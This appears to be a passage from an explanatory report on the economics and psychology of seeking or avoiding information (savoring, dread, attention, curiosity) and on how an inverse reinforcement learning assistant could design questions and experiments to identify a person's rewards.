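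Feedback on an intelligence test produced a similar pattern. Of 600 people who took the test, 18% preferred no feedback to learning whether they had placed above, within or below a range around their own guess. Of these, 71% preferred learning only whether they had placed above the range (positively skewed feedback) to learning the full result, and 56% preferred learning only whether they had placed below the range. Partial feedback would therefore reach some people who avoid the full result, but it would also draw others away from it, since 21% of those willing to hear the full result ranked positively skewed feedback first.

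People may also want useless information because it makes them feel surer of a decision. Eliaz and Schotter's *Paying For Confidence* (2010) tests whether people will pay for news that could not change what they choose. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that there was no wait between the outcome and the news, which left no time for anticipation, and that people cared much less about early news once they had decided. A wish for confidence cannot explain the choices about envelopes or colored balls, because those participants had no decision left to make.

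### Two descriptions of the same odds

The woman who may win a French dinner can face the same uncertainty in two forms. In the first, which economists call an information structure, a coin flip has already decided whether she wins, and a clue tonight will raise her confidence that she won to 75% or lower it to 25%. In the second, called a compound lottery, a draw tonight sets her chance of winning at 75% or 25%, and another draw next week decides whether she wins. The two are equivalent in any theory where she cares only about what she believes and when she believes it.

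Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, found that people preferred early resolution when the experimenter described the choice as an information structure, and late resolution when the experimenter described it as a compound lottery. They were willing to pay for information in the first case and to avoid it in the second. Neither a discount function nor a savoring function of beliefs can explain both results.

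*Timing and Skewness of Information Revelation* tested and ruled out the explanation that timing preferences differ between the two forms because of whether the outcome has already happened. An earlier summary of the work, for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, had given this explanation, which was reasonable because people may feel differently about learning their fate and about having it decided. The paper also found that preferences for skewed news differ between the two forms.

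In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, most people chose to learn an unknown sum of money gradually but an unknown probability all at once, for both gains and losses. The paper suggests that people get "process utility" from the way they take in information. For instance, someone may like seeing a prize revealed digit by digit without caring how long they spend in doubt. A preference learner that attributed such choices to anticipation would then mispredict what the same person wants when the news takes another form.

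### Attention

Small prizes may be poor tests of dread. Falk and Zimmermann (2016), in *Beliefs and Utility*, used painful electric shocks. Each participant picked five envelopes from ten, half of which contained a red card. In one version, three or more red cards meant 30 shocks, starting 15 minutes later. Participants could see their cards immediately or after 12 minutes. The threat was real: people in a separate group wanted €8.30 on average to accept the shocks.

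Of 92 people, 76% wanted to know immediately whether they would receive shocks. They could do nothing to prevent the shocks, though some may have wanted time to prepare themselves mentally. Falk and Zimmermann also varied the odds by changing how many red cards led to shocks. Whether the chance of shocks was 0.4%, 50% or 99.6%, more than 73% wanted to know immediately.

The odds may still matter despite these similar shares. At 99.6%, the cards convey almost no new information, but the choice was free, so even someone with a very slight preference for early news would take it. Charging for early news would have shown whether that preference was weaker at 99.6% than at 50%.

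Fewer people wanted to see their cards immediately when they had something else to think about. Among participants who took a general knowledge quiz during the 12 minutes, with cash prizes for good scores, 48% wanted to see their cards immediately, compared with 80% of a group who had nothing to do. Each group had only 30 people, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

Falk and Zimmermann repeated the comparison with a chance of winning €2 in place of the shocks, to check whether the quiz-takers had just wanted to keep their concentration. This time, 69% of the quiz-takers wanted early news, compared with 62% of the others. So the quiz made people put off news about shocks but not about money. The published version, *Attention and Dread*, also reports that distraction makes later news more attractive, and that the odds do not seem to matter.

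Russell Golman and George Loewenstein predicted this effect of distraction. In their theory, a belief's effect on well-being depends on how much attention a person pays to it, and news attracts attention. People are also curious, which gives them a reason to want news even when it may be bad.

Suppose that, at full attention, certainty of the shocks feels like −1 and a 50% chance of them feels like −0.5. With nothing else to do, a participant gives the shocks her full attention whether or not she has seen the cards. Looking and waiting then both average −0.5, so a little curiosity is enough to make her look. With the quiz, her attention is 0.2 if she waits and 0.6 if she has seen the cards. Waiting feels like 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1, while looking feels like 0.5 × 0.6 × (−1) = −0.3 on average. She waits unless her curiosity is worth more than 0.2.

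Her feelings in this example are linear in her beliefs, so she would not care when she got news if her attention did not change. Changes in attention can therefore produce a preference that an analyst would otherwise attribute to savoring or dread that is nonlinear in beliefs.

It can also explain why someone's attitude to news changes with the odds. Suppose a patient feels 1 if he is sure he is healthy and −1 if he is sure he is ill, with the same levels of attention as before. If his chance of being healthy is 90%, these feelings average 0.8. Weighted by attention, that gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without a test and an average of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 after one, so he wants the test. At 10%, the values are −0.16 and −0.48, so he refuses it. Eliaz and Spiegler proved that this kind of reversal is impossible, over a full range of tests, when utility depends only on a person's current belief. It is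 possible here because utility also depends on whether something has just reminded him of that belief.

Five experiments in *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information*, with a total of 2,361 participants, support the theory. People were more inclined to seek information when it seemed more important (even if they could not use it), when they expected it to be favorable, and when the question had come up more recently. Savoring, dread and discounting do not explain the effect of recency, because the stakes and the odds stay the same over a few minutes.

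The results on favorable news agree with a 2011 study by Eil and Rao, which, according to *Subjective functions*, found that people tend to avoid information about their looks or intelligence after a hint that the news may lower their expectations. The evidence from shocks is less clear. Falk and Zimmermann varied the odds only in groups without a quiz. People in those groups could hardly think about anything but the shocks, and Golman and Loewenstein's theory also predicts that the odds will not matter there. Varying the odds in groups with a quiz would have been a better test.

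### Curiosity and surprise

People might also seek useless news because they dislike uncertainty. To separate this motive from savoring, researchers can let people learn about only one part of what they will receive.

Suppose the computer draws two prizes, and a participant will get both. One is between 220 and 380 points, and the other is between 170 and 250. She may see one of them now. If she wants to be as sure as possible of her total, she should look at the first, because its range is twice as wide. Now suppose the narrow range has the higher average, say 260 to 340, and the wide one runs from 130 to 290. Looking at the wide one still removes more uncertainty about the total, but looking at the narrow one lets her savor a prize that is larger on average.

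In an experiment with 257 people, who each made 90 such choices, both motives mattered. About 72% tended to look at the prize with the higher average, and most of these also tended to look at the one with the wider range. Only 17% cared about the range alone. When the draws were losses instead of gains, 51% of 140 people tended to look at the smaller expected loss and 17% at the larger one. People do want to reduce uncertainty, but that motive alone does not explain most people's choices.

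The Kreps-Porteus model does not explain them either, because under that model the participant has reason to care only about her total. A savoring model fits the data only if people savor each prize separately, and savor a certain prize more than twice as much as an even chance of it.

Participants were probably not savoring these prizes. A draw of 300 points was worth 60 cents, and it counted only if the computer later picked that round out of 90. They may just have preferred looking at large gains over small ones, and at small losses over large ones. Golman and Loewenstein's theory, in which people seek information they like thinking about, predicts the same thing.

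In the model by Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), the value of savoring a future reward depends partly on the prediction error that news of the reward produces. The model therefore predicts that people enjoy looking forward to a reward more when the good news was unexpected than when the reward was certain all along.

This could explain the pigeons that gave up half their food for an informative light. Suppose food is worth 1, savoring it during the delay is normally worth 2, and surprise multiplies savoring by 1 + 4s, where s is the rise in the probability of food. An option that always leads to food involves no surprise and is worth 1 + 2 = 3. The other option shows a green light half of the time, which raises the probability of food from 50% to 100%, so savoring is worth 2 × 3 = 6 and the total is 7. Otherwise it shows a red light, which means no food and nothing to savor. This option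 is worth 3.5 on average, so the pigeon prefers it. If the colors carried no information, it would be worth only 1.5. In this explanation the pigeons' estimates are correct, whereas *Subjective functions* attributes their choices to underestimating delayed food.

Surprise can make bad news worse in the same way. If p is the chance of an illness and certainty of it feels like −1, the average dread without a test is p. Suppose a bad result multiplies dread by 1 plus the rise in probability. Testing then raises average dread to p × (1 + (1 − p)), an increase of p(1 − p). The two patients with opposite hopes suffered the same loss, although their feelings were curved and did not depend on surprise.

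We cannot distinguish these explanations by offering a choice between the truth and silence, but we can by offering a vaguer test. Consider the earlier test that raises a patient's estimated chance of illness from 50% to 75% four times in ten and otherwise lowers it to 33%. For the original patients, this test caused a loss of 0.04, about a sixth of the loss from the truth. If surprise multiplies dread after movements in either direction, the loss is 0.11, more than two fifths of the loss from the truth. Relative to what they would pay to avoid the truth, patients affected by surprise will pay more to avoid the vague test.

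The choices between two prizes are evidence against the original model by Iigaya and colleagues. Like Kreps and Porteus's model, it makes the value of news depend on the total reward, so it predicts that people will always look at the prize with the wider range.

### Why the findings conflict

Most people in laboratories want early news, even about electric shocks, while many people outside them avoid medical results. One likely reason is that avoiding news helps less in a laboratory. A participant who declines to open an envelope learns its contents half an hour later and has little else to think about until then, whereas someone who declines a Huntington's test may live for years without knowing and can fill that time with work, family and friends. If attention matters as much as Falk and Zimmermann's quiz suggests, laboratory experiments without distractions will underestimate how often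 people avoid news.

The usefulness of news can also hide how people feel about it. In the laboratory, where clues have no practical use, most people prefer positively skewed clues. In the Alzheimer's study, people who wanted the full test would pay slightly more on average for the test for the risky variant ($22.30) than for the protective one ($20.40), presumably because that test would help them more. Those who refused the full test had the opposite preference. An analyst who looked only at the average would miss this difference, and one who looked only at people willing to take a test would conclude that feelings hardly matter.

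Gains and losses may differ because dread is stronger than savoring. *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* estimates both from British surveys that followed about 14,000 people between 1991 and 2024. According to PsyPost, the researchers looked at how people's well-being changed when they expected to be better or worse off financially in the next year. They controlled for personality traits such as neuroticism, but something else might still have affected both expectations and well-being.

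The paper suggests that people who are averse to dread may be less willing to seek upsetting information about their health. But whether someone avoids news also depends on the curvature of dread as a function of their beliefs and on where their attention goes. An analyst who knows that dread is six times as strong as savoring can estimate how large an effect to expect, but can't tell from that ratio whether people will seek bad news or avoid it.

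Attitudes to gradual news also differ between money and pain. In another part of Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, about 90% of participants preferred seeing all five cards at once to seeing one every three minutes. This was more than the 76% who preferred to see all five immediately rather than later, so a dislike of delay is unlikely to be the only reason. But Nielsen found no such aversion, and neither did Zimmermann's earlier study of lotteries for money. Small disappointments on the way to a prize may not bother people much, whereas changing odds of pain may keep their attention on the pain.

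*Information and Temptation* (2023) finds evidence that people's preferences for information itself, apart from its use, are dynamically inconsistent. For example, a person might want to open an envelope immediately without having planned to. Two studies of the same people could therefore produce different results if participants chose in advance in one and on the spot in the other.

Choices for other people may be a poor guide to anticipation. Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Risk taking on behalf of others*, asked participants to choose between a lottery and a safe alternative for someone else, and varied how long the result would stay unknown. If participants had expected the other person to suffer while waiting, a longer delay should have made them more cautious. The delay had no effect on average, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large one. Participants also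 relied more on their own risk attitudes than on those they believed other people had. This is a problem for Kőszegi's suggestion that an analyst could learn about a person's feelings by asking someone who knows them to choose on their behalf.

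## How to collect data and build a learner that separates the explanations

Even if an assistant has watched the woman long enough to know exactly how often she makes each choice in each situation, it still can't work out her rewards. A reward function has more unknown values than those frequencies can determine.

### Counting the unknowns

If a person can be in any of n states and has k actions in each, their reward function has nk values. The probabilities of the k actions in a state add up to 1, so behavior provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. With 10 states and 3 actions, the learner has to infer 30 rewards from 20 numbers.

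Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the ten missing numbers correspond to the long-run values of the ten states. The learner can make up any value v(s) for each state and still find rewards that fit the behavior perfectly:

r(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the person chooses action a in state s, and α is the softmax parameter. If the learner sets every v(s) to zero, the reward for an action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it, divided by α. Those rewards describe someone who never thinks ahead, and they fit as well as the true ones.

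This count assumes that the learner knows how the person discounts and what they think each action leads to. Inferring these too adds 271 unknowns: a discount factor, and nine probabilities for each of the 30 state-action pairs. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually avoid this by assuming people's beliefs are correct, which fails for the man who thinks his risk of Huntington's disease is 5%. Sometimes the analyst can assume the reward instead and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the reward is winning the game, so a player's serves reveal how they think each kind of serve affects their chances.

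To supply the n missing numbers, analysts often choose an anchor action and assume they know its reward in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, so a reward of zero is plausible. But Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" in general. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly, but its other rewards, and possibly its predictions for new situations, are wrong too.

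### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose one woman gets 10 from eating a French dinner and nothing from booking it. Another gets 9 from booking it a week ahead, nothing from the meal, and −10 if she cancels. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per week, a booking is worth 9 to each of them. Once they have booked, going is worth 10 more than canceling to each of them. Data on when they book and cancel therefore isn't enough for a learner to identify which of them enjoys the food.

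The rewards of these two women differ by γh(s′) − h(s), where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and h is 10 when a woman has a booking and 0 otherwise. Adding such terms is called reward shaping, and engineers use it to help artificial agents learn faster. It doesn't change choices because the terms cancel. The first step adds γh(s₁) − h(s₀), and the next adds γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁) after discounting. After T steps, only γ^T h(s_T) − h(s₀) remains. The h(s₀) term is the same for every plan because they all start in the same state, and the other term vanishes if the process never ends and h is bounded. If the process stops, h must be zero in every final state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

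Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which plans are best. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other addition that depends on transitions between states is safe in every environment.

We might be able to tell the two women apart if the restaurant started turning away half of its bookings at the door. A booking would then be worth 4.5 to the woman who enjoys the food. It would still be worth 9 to the other woman if she minds only when she cancels the dinner herself. If they were offered a takeaway worth 6 tonight in place of a booking, the first woman would accept and the second would refuse. But if the second woman loses 10 however she misses the dinner, a booking is worth 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to her too, and the two women would still make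 the same choice.

### Making the belief the state

Suppose the state is the woman's belief about her chance of winning a dinner, which the learner tracks in steps of ten percentage points from 0% to 100%. If she can listen to news or not at each of these 11 beliefs, the learner has to infer 22 rewards from only 11 independent choice probabilities. This leaves one number undetermined at each belief, and together these numbers form a curve h(b).

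So the learner can't detect a reward of γh(b′) − h(b), where b and b′ are the beliefs before and after a message. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a paper on finding the source of a smell from occasional whiffs, gives the same result for any agent that acts on its beliefs.

For example, let h(b) = 10b², and suppose a coin flip has decided whether the woman gets a dinner next week. The table shows the feelings that the reward h(b) adds to what she gets from the dinner itself.

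| | Tonight | Next week, after discounting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears tonight that she won | 6.5 | −9 | −2.5 |
| Hears tonight that she lost | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Waits until next week | −0.25 | −2.25 | −2.5 |

She is delighted to hear that she won, but feels a letdown when the dinner is over and she has nothing left to look forward to. The letdown exactly cancels the delight, so she doesn't mind whether she hears sooner or later. If she felt only savoring of A(m) = m²/50 during the week, with no letdown, she would want to hear tonight. The learner can therefore detect curved savoring unless later feelings cancel it.

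Curiosity can cancel out in a similar way. Wei studies agents that get part of their reward from information gain, the expected reduction in their uncertainty. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If the woman hears the result tonight, she gains one bit. If a clue tonight moves her chance of winning to 75% or 25%, she gains 0.19 bits now and 0.81 at the door. Both add up to one bit, so if she values only information gain and doesn't discount, she is indifferent. If she discounts, she prefers to get more of the information tonight.

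Anchors are especially risky in a model of beliefs. Suppose the man at risk of Huntington's disease cannot use his result. Dread gives him a utility of −1 while he is unsure, −6 if he knows he carries the gene and 0 if he knows he doesn't. Listening gives him −3 on average and refusing gives him −1, so he would give up as much as 2 to avoid hearing. Using refusal as the anchor because it involves doing nothing, and so giving it a reward of zero at every belief, assumes that he feels nothing while he waits. The learner will then wrongly infer that he dislikes the act of listening by 2, and might suggest a doctor who explains results more briefly.

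### Changing the information

Cao and colleagues show that data from a second environment can supply the missing information, if the person has the same rewards in both environments and the same actions lead to sufficiently different states. Applying their formula to each environment gives two expressions for the same reward. Setting these equal gives nk equations for the 2n unknown values. Solving them leaves only a constant unknown, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the person's choices.

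In a model of beliefs, the signal determines which states an action leads to, so the analyst can create a new environment by changing what the doctor says. Suppose the doctor offers to read the man a sentence of the same length that only confirms the laboratory has his sample. A learner that has attributed his earlier refusals to a dislike of listening predicts, with α = 1, that he will refuse this sentence 88% of the time, the same rate as for the result. If he dreads the result and doesn't mind listening, he will refuse it only half the time.

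Four changes would be useful, as long as the prizes, the effort and any later actions stay the same:

- An empty message that takes as long to hear as the real one reveals any dislike of listening.
- Messages that vary in accuracy and skew reveal where feelings curve.
- A message that comes earlier or later, with the outcome on a fixed date, reveals whether the effect grows with the length of the wait.
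- Different starting odds reveal whether one curve can explain all of the person's choices.

However, no set of signals fully satisfies Cao and colleagues' condition, because Eliaz and Spiegler proved that adding a linear function of the belief to the reward doesn't change which signals a person chooses. To learn the slope of that function, the analyst has to let the person choose between outcomes, and in those choices linear savoring looks like a discount function.

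An assistant needs the missing slope to decide whether to surprise the woman with a dinner, but not if it only decides when to pass on news. Rawat and Rust cite a related result from *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that a learner given suitable environments can predict behavior in a new environment without fully identifying the reward.

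Cao and colleagues also show that an analyst could identify rewards by observing behavior under the same rewards but two different discount factors. This is less practical for studying anticipation, because the analyst can't change the woman's discount factor and would have to find someone who shares her feelings about every belief but is more or less patient.

The method in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also uses several environments. It checks that the person's strategy in each environment has a lower cost there than the strategies they used in the others, and each extra environment narrows the range of possible costs. Its environments share the same signal and differ in the penalties for wrong decisions. A study of anticipation should instead vary the signal and keep the penalties fixed.

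The analyst must also decide what the learner will assume and what it will infer. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a framework with one rule for how people turn observations into beliefs and another for how they turn beliefs into actions. It also allows for agents whose utility depends on their beliefs. For choices about lottery news, the analyst could show people the posterior after each message, so that the learner can reasonably assume their beliefs are correct. The analyst could also include an empty message to measure the effort of listening. The learner could then estimate the curve of feelings and the amount of noise from the remaining choices.

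### Bus engines

One of the best-known data sets in this field shows how much a wrong model can distort the results. In 1987, John Rust studied Harold Zuercher, who managed a fleet of buses and decided each month whether to replace each engine. Replacing an engine was expensive, but maintenance became more expensive as an engine's mileage grew. Rust assumed that Zuercher's preferences were time-separable, meaning that total utility is a sum of discounted amounts for separate dates. Someone with such preferences doesn't care when uncertainty resolves.

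Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, reanalyzed Zuercher's decisions with a form of Epstein-Zin preferences, which let a person's attitude to risk differ from their attitude to uneven income over time. They also modeled the buses as earning money for each mile. The softmax formula does not hold for these preferences, so they estimated choice probabilities by simulation.

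| | Separable | Non-separable |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to risk | 0.146 | 0.102 |
| Aversion to uneven income | 0.146 | 0.556 |
| Maintenance cost | 0.033 | 0.108 |
| Revenue | 0.102 | 0.053 |

The non-separable estimates imply that Zuercher preferred late resolution. They also put the cost of maintenance at more than three times the separable estimate, and revenue at half. Lu and colleagues then imagined a program that pays him a fixed sum each month in place of revenue that depends on mileage. The sum that would leave him equally well off is $120 a month in the separable model and $61.60 in the non-separable one, so a government that used the separable model would offer almost twice as much as it needed to. Lu and colleagues attach these figures to the opposite models in their introduction, but they explain in their results section that someone who prefers late resolution minds uncertain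 revenue less, which fits the lower figure for the non-separable model.

The evidence for late resolution is weak. Lu and colleagues reject separable preferences at the 10% level but not at 5% (p = 0.097). Their risk aversion estimate of 0.102 has a standard error of 0.509, larger than the gap between the two kinds of aversion. They also fixed the discount factor and the replacement cost in advance, and left open which parameters such data can identify.

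Zuercher never chose when to receive information, either. Kubler and colleagues point out that no standard model can combine consistent plans, separate attitudes to risk and time, and indifference to when risk resolves. So when Lu and colleagues let Zuercher's attitudes to risk and time differ, their model had to give him a preference for early or late resolution. To find out whether someone likes early news, an analyst should let them choose when to receive it.

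### What each kind of data can show

The table shows the choices we would expect from a person if a single explanation fit them completely. In "Free news", the person chooses when to hear news they can't use. In "Paid avoidance", they can pay not to hear that news, even though listening takes no effort and they have already fixed any later choices. "Varied priors" means repeating the offer of news at different odds.

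| | Dated outcomes | Free news | Paid avoidance | Commitment | Repeated choices | Varied priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear anticipation | May delay treats and hurry chores | Indifferent | Never | May pay to stop later delays of treats | Stable | Indifferent |
| Curved anticipation | May delay treats and hurry chores | Seeks or avoids it | Yes, if feelings are concave | May pay to stop later delays or protect a hope | Stable | Price depends on the odds |
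| Exponential discounting | Treats early, chores late | Indifferent | Never | Never | Stable | Indifferent |
| Present-biased discounting | Treats early, chores late | Indifferent | Never | May pay to stop rushing treats or delaying chores | Stable if delays are the same | Indifferent |
| Softmax noise | Better option more often | Even split | Less than half the time | Less than half the time | Vary at random | Even split |
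| False belief | Depends on what they expect | Indifferent, unless it seems useful | Never | Only against an imagined temptation | Change once corrected | Indifferent, unless it seems useful |

Of the explanations in the table, only curved anticipation predicts that someone will consistently pay to avoid free news. Several explanations outside the table predict it too, including Kreps-Porteus preferences, feelings about changes in belief, and shifts of attention. More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. The woman may savor her dinners, put off her tax return and sometimes press the wrong button, so a learner should estimate how much each explanation contributes.

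The commitment column needs prices as well as choices, because Strack and Taubinsky showed that choices alone rarely separate time inconsistency from changing tastes.

### Five questions about a dinner

Suppose an assistant wants to know why the woman put off her French dinner. One unit of utility is worth $4 to her, and her savoring follows A(m) = m²/50. The assistant doesn't know this and asks five questions.

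1. Would she like each of ten treats this weekend or next? The assistant describes each treat in full, so that she doesn't expect a better one next week. She chooses next weekend nine times. Exponential and present-biased discounting both predict that she would choose this weekend. If she chose at random, she would pick next weekend nine or more times only about 1% of the time. Savoring and a rising discount function remain.
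2. A coin flip has decided whether she gets a dinner worth 10 next week. What would she pay to hear tonight instead of at the door? The assistant offers a babysitter she can cancel for free, so she doesn't need time to plan. She would pay $2. Linear savoring and a rising discount function both predict that she would pay nothing.
3. What would she pay if the prize were a café lunch worth 2? She would pay 8 cents. A habit of opening messages, or curiosity about the coin itself, would make her pay the same as before.
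4. What would she pay to hear about the dinner if her chance of winning were 10% or 90%? She would pay 72 cents in both cases. The assistant asks this because her feelings might be linear, with the news only making her think about the dinner more. If her attention were 0.2 without news and 0.6 with it, she would pay 32 cents at 10%, $1.60 at 50% and $2.88 at 90%.
5. What would she pay for early news of a cash prize that she values as much as the dinner, paid on the same night? If she would pay less than $2, simple Kreps-Porteus preferences can't explain her choices, because they depend only on odds and utilities. If she would also pay $2, both savoring and Kreps-Porteus preferences remain possible.

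The assistant should choose each question to distinguish between the remaining explanations, because more questions like the first would not have separated savoring from a rising discount function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar procedure, in which the learner chooses each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. If the learner can design any environment, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

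A larger prize also makes the answers more informative. Suppose the woman's choices include softmax noise with α = 1, and the assistant only asks whether she wants to hear tonight. Early news of the dinner is worth 0.5 to her, so she says yes 62% of the time. If she says yes nine times out of ten, the answers are only 5 times as likely under convex savoring as under indifference. Doubling the prize's value to 20 makes early news worth 2, and the same answers are then 39 times as likely. Doubling the prize helps more here than asking a few extra times.

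The woman may also be guessing how the wait would feel, if she has never waited a week for a prize she knew she had won. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that what an observer can learn from such a person depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, they can identify the best option but not how much better it is. The observer can recover the rewards, apart from a constant, if the person chooses with softmax noise and the person's estimates become accurate over time. The assistant should therefore ask about prices again after the woman has waited for a few prizes.

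### Asking people how they feel

The assistant could also just ask the woman whether she enjoyed looking forward to the dinner. Whether economists should use such answers is a matter of dispute. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, oppose it. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, set out two of their arguments:

- Economic models are only meant to explain choices, so brain scans and reported feelings can't confirm or refute them.
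- If two models predict different choices, choice data can separate them, and if they predict the same choices, economists have no reason to care which is right.

The second argument is strong when the aim is to predict choices. If savoring and Kreps-Porteus preferences both imply that the woman will pay $2 for early news, a company that sells early news doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

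But other people can put someone in situations that the person could never choose. In a 2010 lecture, *Emotional Realities and Economic Modeling*, Caplin gives the example of a man who may develop an incurable disease in ten years. Let p be his belief that he is healthy. His utility is (1 − a) + ap if he is healthy and cp if he is ill, where a and c measure how much his belief matters to him in each case. A signal that is equally likely to raise or lower p by δ then changes his expected utility by (a − c)δ².

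Suppose one man has a = 0.2 and c = 0.5, and another has a = 0.6 and c = 0.9. For both, a − c is −0.3. At even odds, learning the truth would change each man's expected utility by −0.3 × 0.25 = −0.075, so both refuse to learn it. They make the same choice about every signal at every prior.

Suppose a doctor knows that both men are ill, while each still thinks he has an even chance of being ill. Telling them would reduce the first man's utility by 0.25 and the second's by 0.45. If their sisters might carry the same gene and would benefit from knowing, the doctor has to weigh that benefit against these losses. The men's choices can't reveal the losses, because offering either man a choice between being ill and hopeful and being ill and informed would require telling him he was ill.

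*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that economists already use evidence other than choices, because standard theory includes claims that no choice procedure could reveal.

Caplin and Dean accept part of the criticism. They agree that researchers shouldn't use brain scans or reports to judge models that make no predictions about such data. They think researchers should instead build new models that predict the extra data, and explain what the data are for. One use is to narrow down the very large number of models that might explain a person's behavior.

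Caplin and Dean's main example is how people search through a list of options. If someone picks x from one list and y from another that also contains x, perhaps they never noticed x the second time. Any set of final choices can be explained this way, so Caplin and Dean propose also recording how a person's provisional choice changes during the search. In their planned experiment, people could change their selection at any time, and the selection that counted would be the one in place at a random moment. This would give people a reason to always keep selected the best option they had found so far. If people switch only to better options, as the theory assumes, their switches should never form a cycle, which can be tested with the recorded choices.

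Caplin and Dean also discuss dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that may signal how much better an event is than the person expected. If it does, researchers could use it to work out what people expected, which might help show whether the man who says his risk is 5% really believes it. At the time, the researchers were still testing whether dopamine works this way.

Feelings are harder to measure than provisional choices. Caplin and Leahy had already suggested surveys and physiological measures, and Caplin's lecture adds eye tracking and records of how people spend their time, but he says such data are challenging to use. Researchers have to decide which feelings matter, what produces them and how to measure them.

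The assistant could try this by asking the woman, while she waits, to rate her pleasure from 0 to 10. Suppose she gives an average of 8 when she is sure of a dinner and 2 when her chance is one half. Her pleasure at even odds is then a quarter of her pleasure at certainty, as A(m) = m²/50 implies. But she may save high numbers for certainties, and then linear savoring would produce the same ratings.

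The assistant could check whether her ratings reflect how she feels by using them to predict choices it has not yet seen. Suppose savoring is worth $8 to her when the outcome is certain and, going by her ratings, $2 when it has a half chance. Early news should then be worth 0.5 × 8 − 2 = $2 to her. If she would pay about that much, and her ratings at other odds also predict what she would pay, the ratings probably reflect how she feels. If her ratings rise in a straight line with the odds but she still pays $2, she may want the news for a reason other than savoring, such as a private plan or her attitude to risk.
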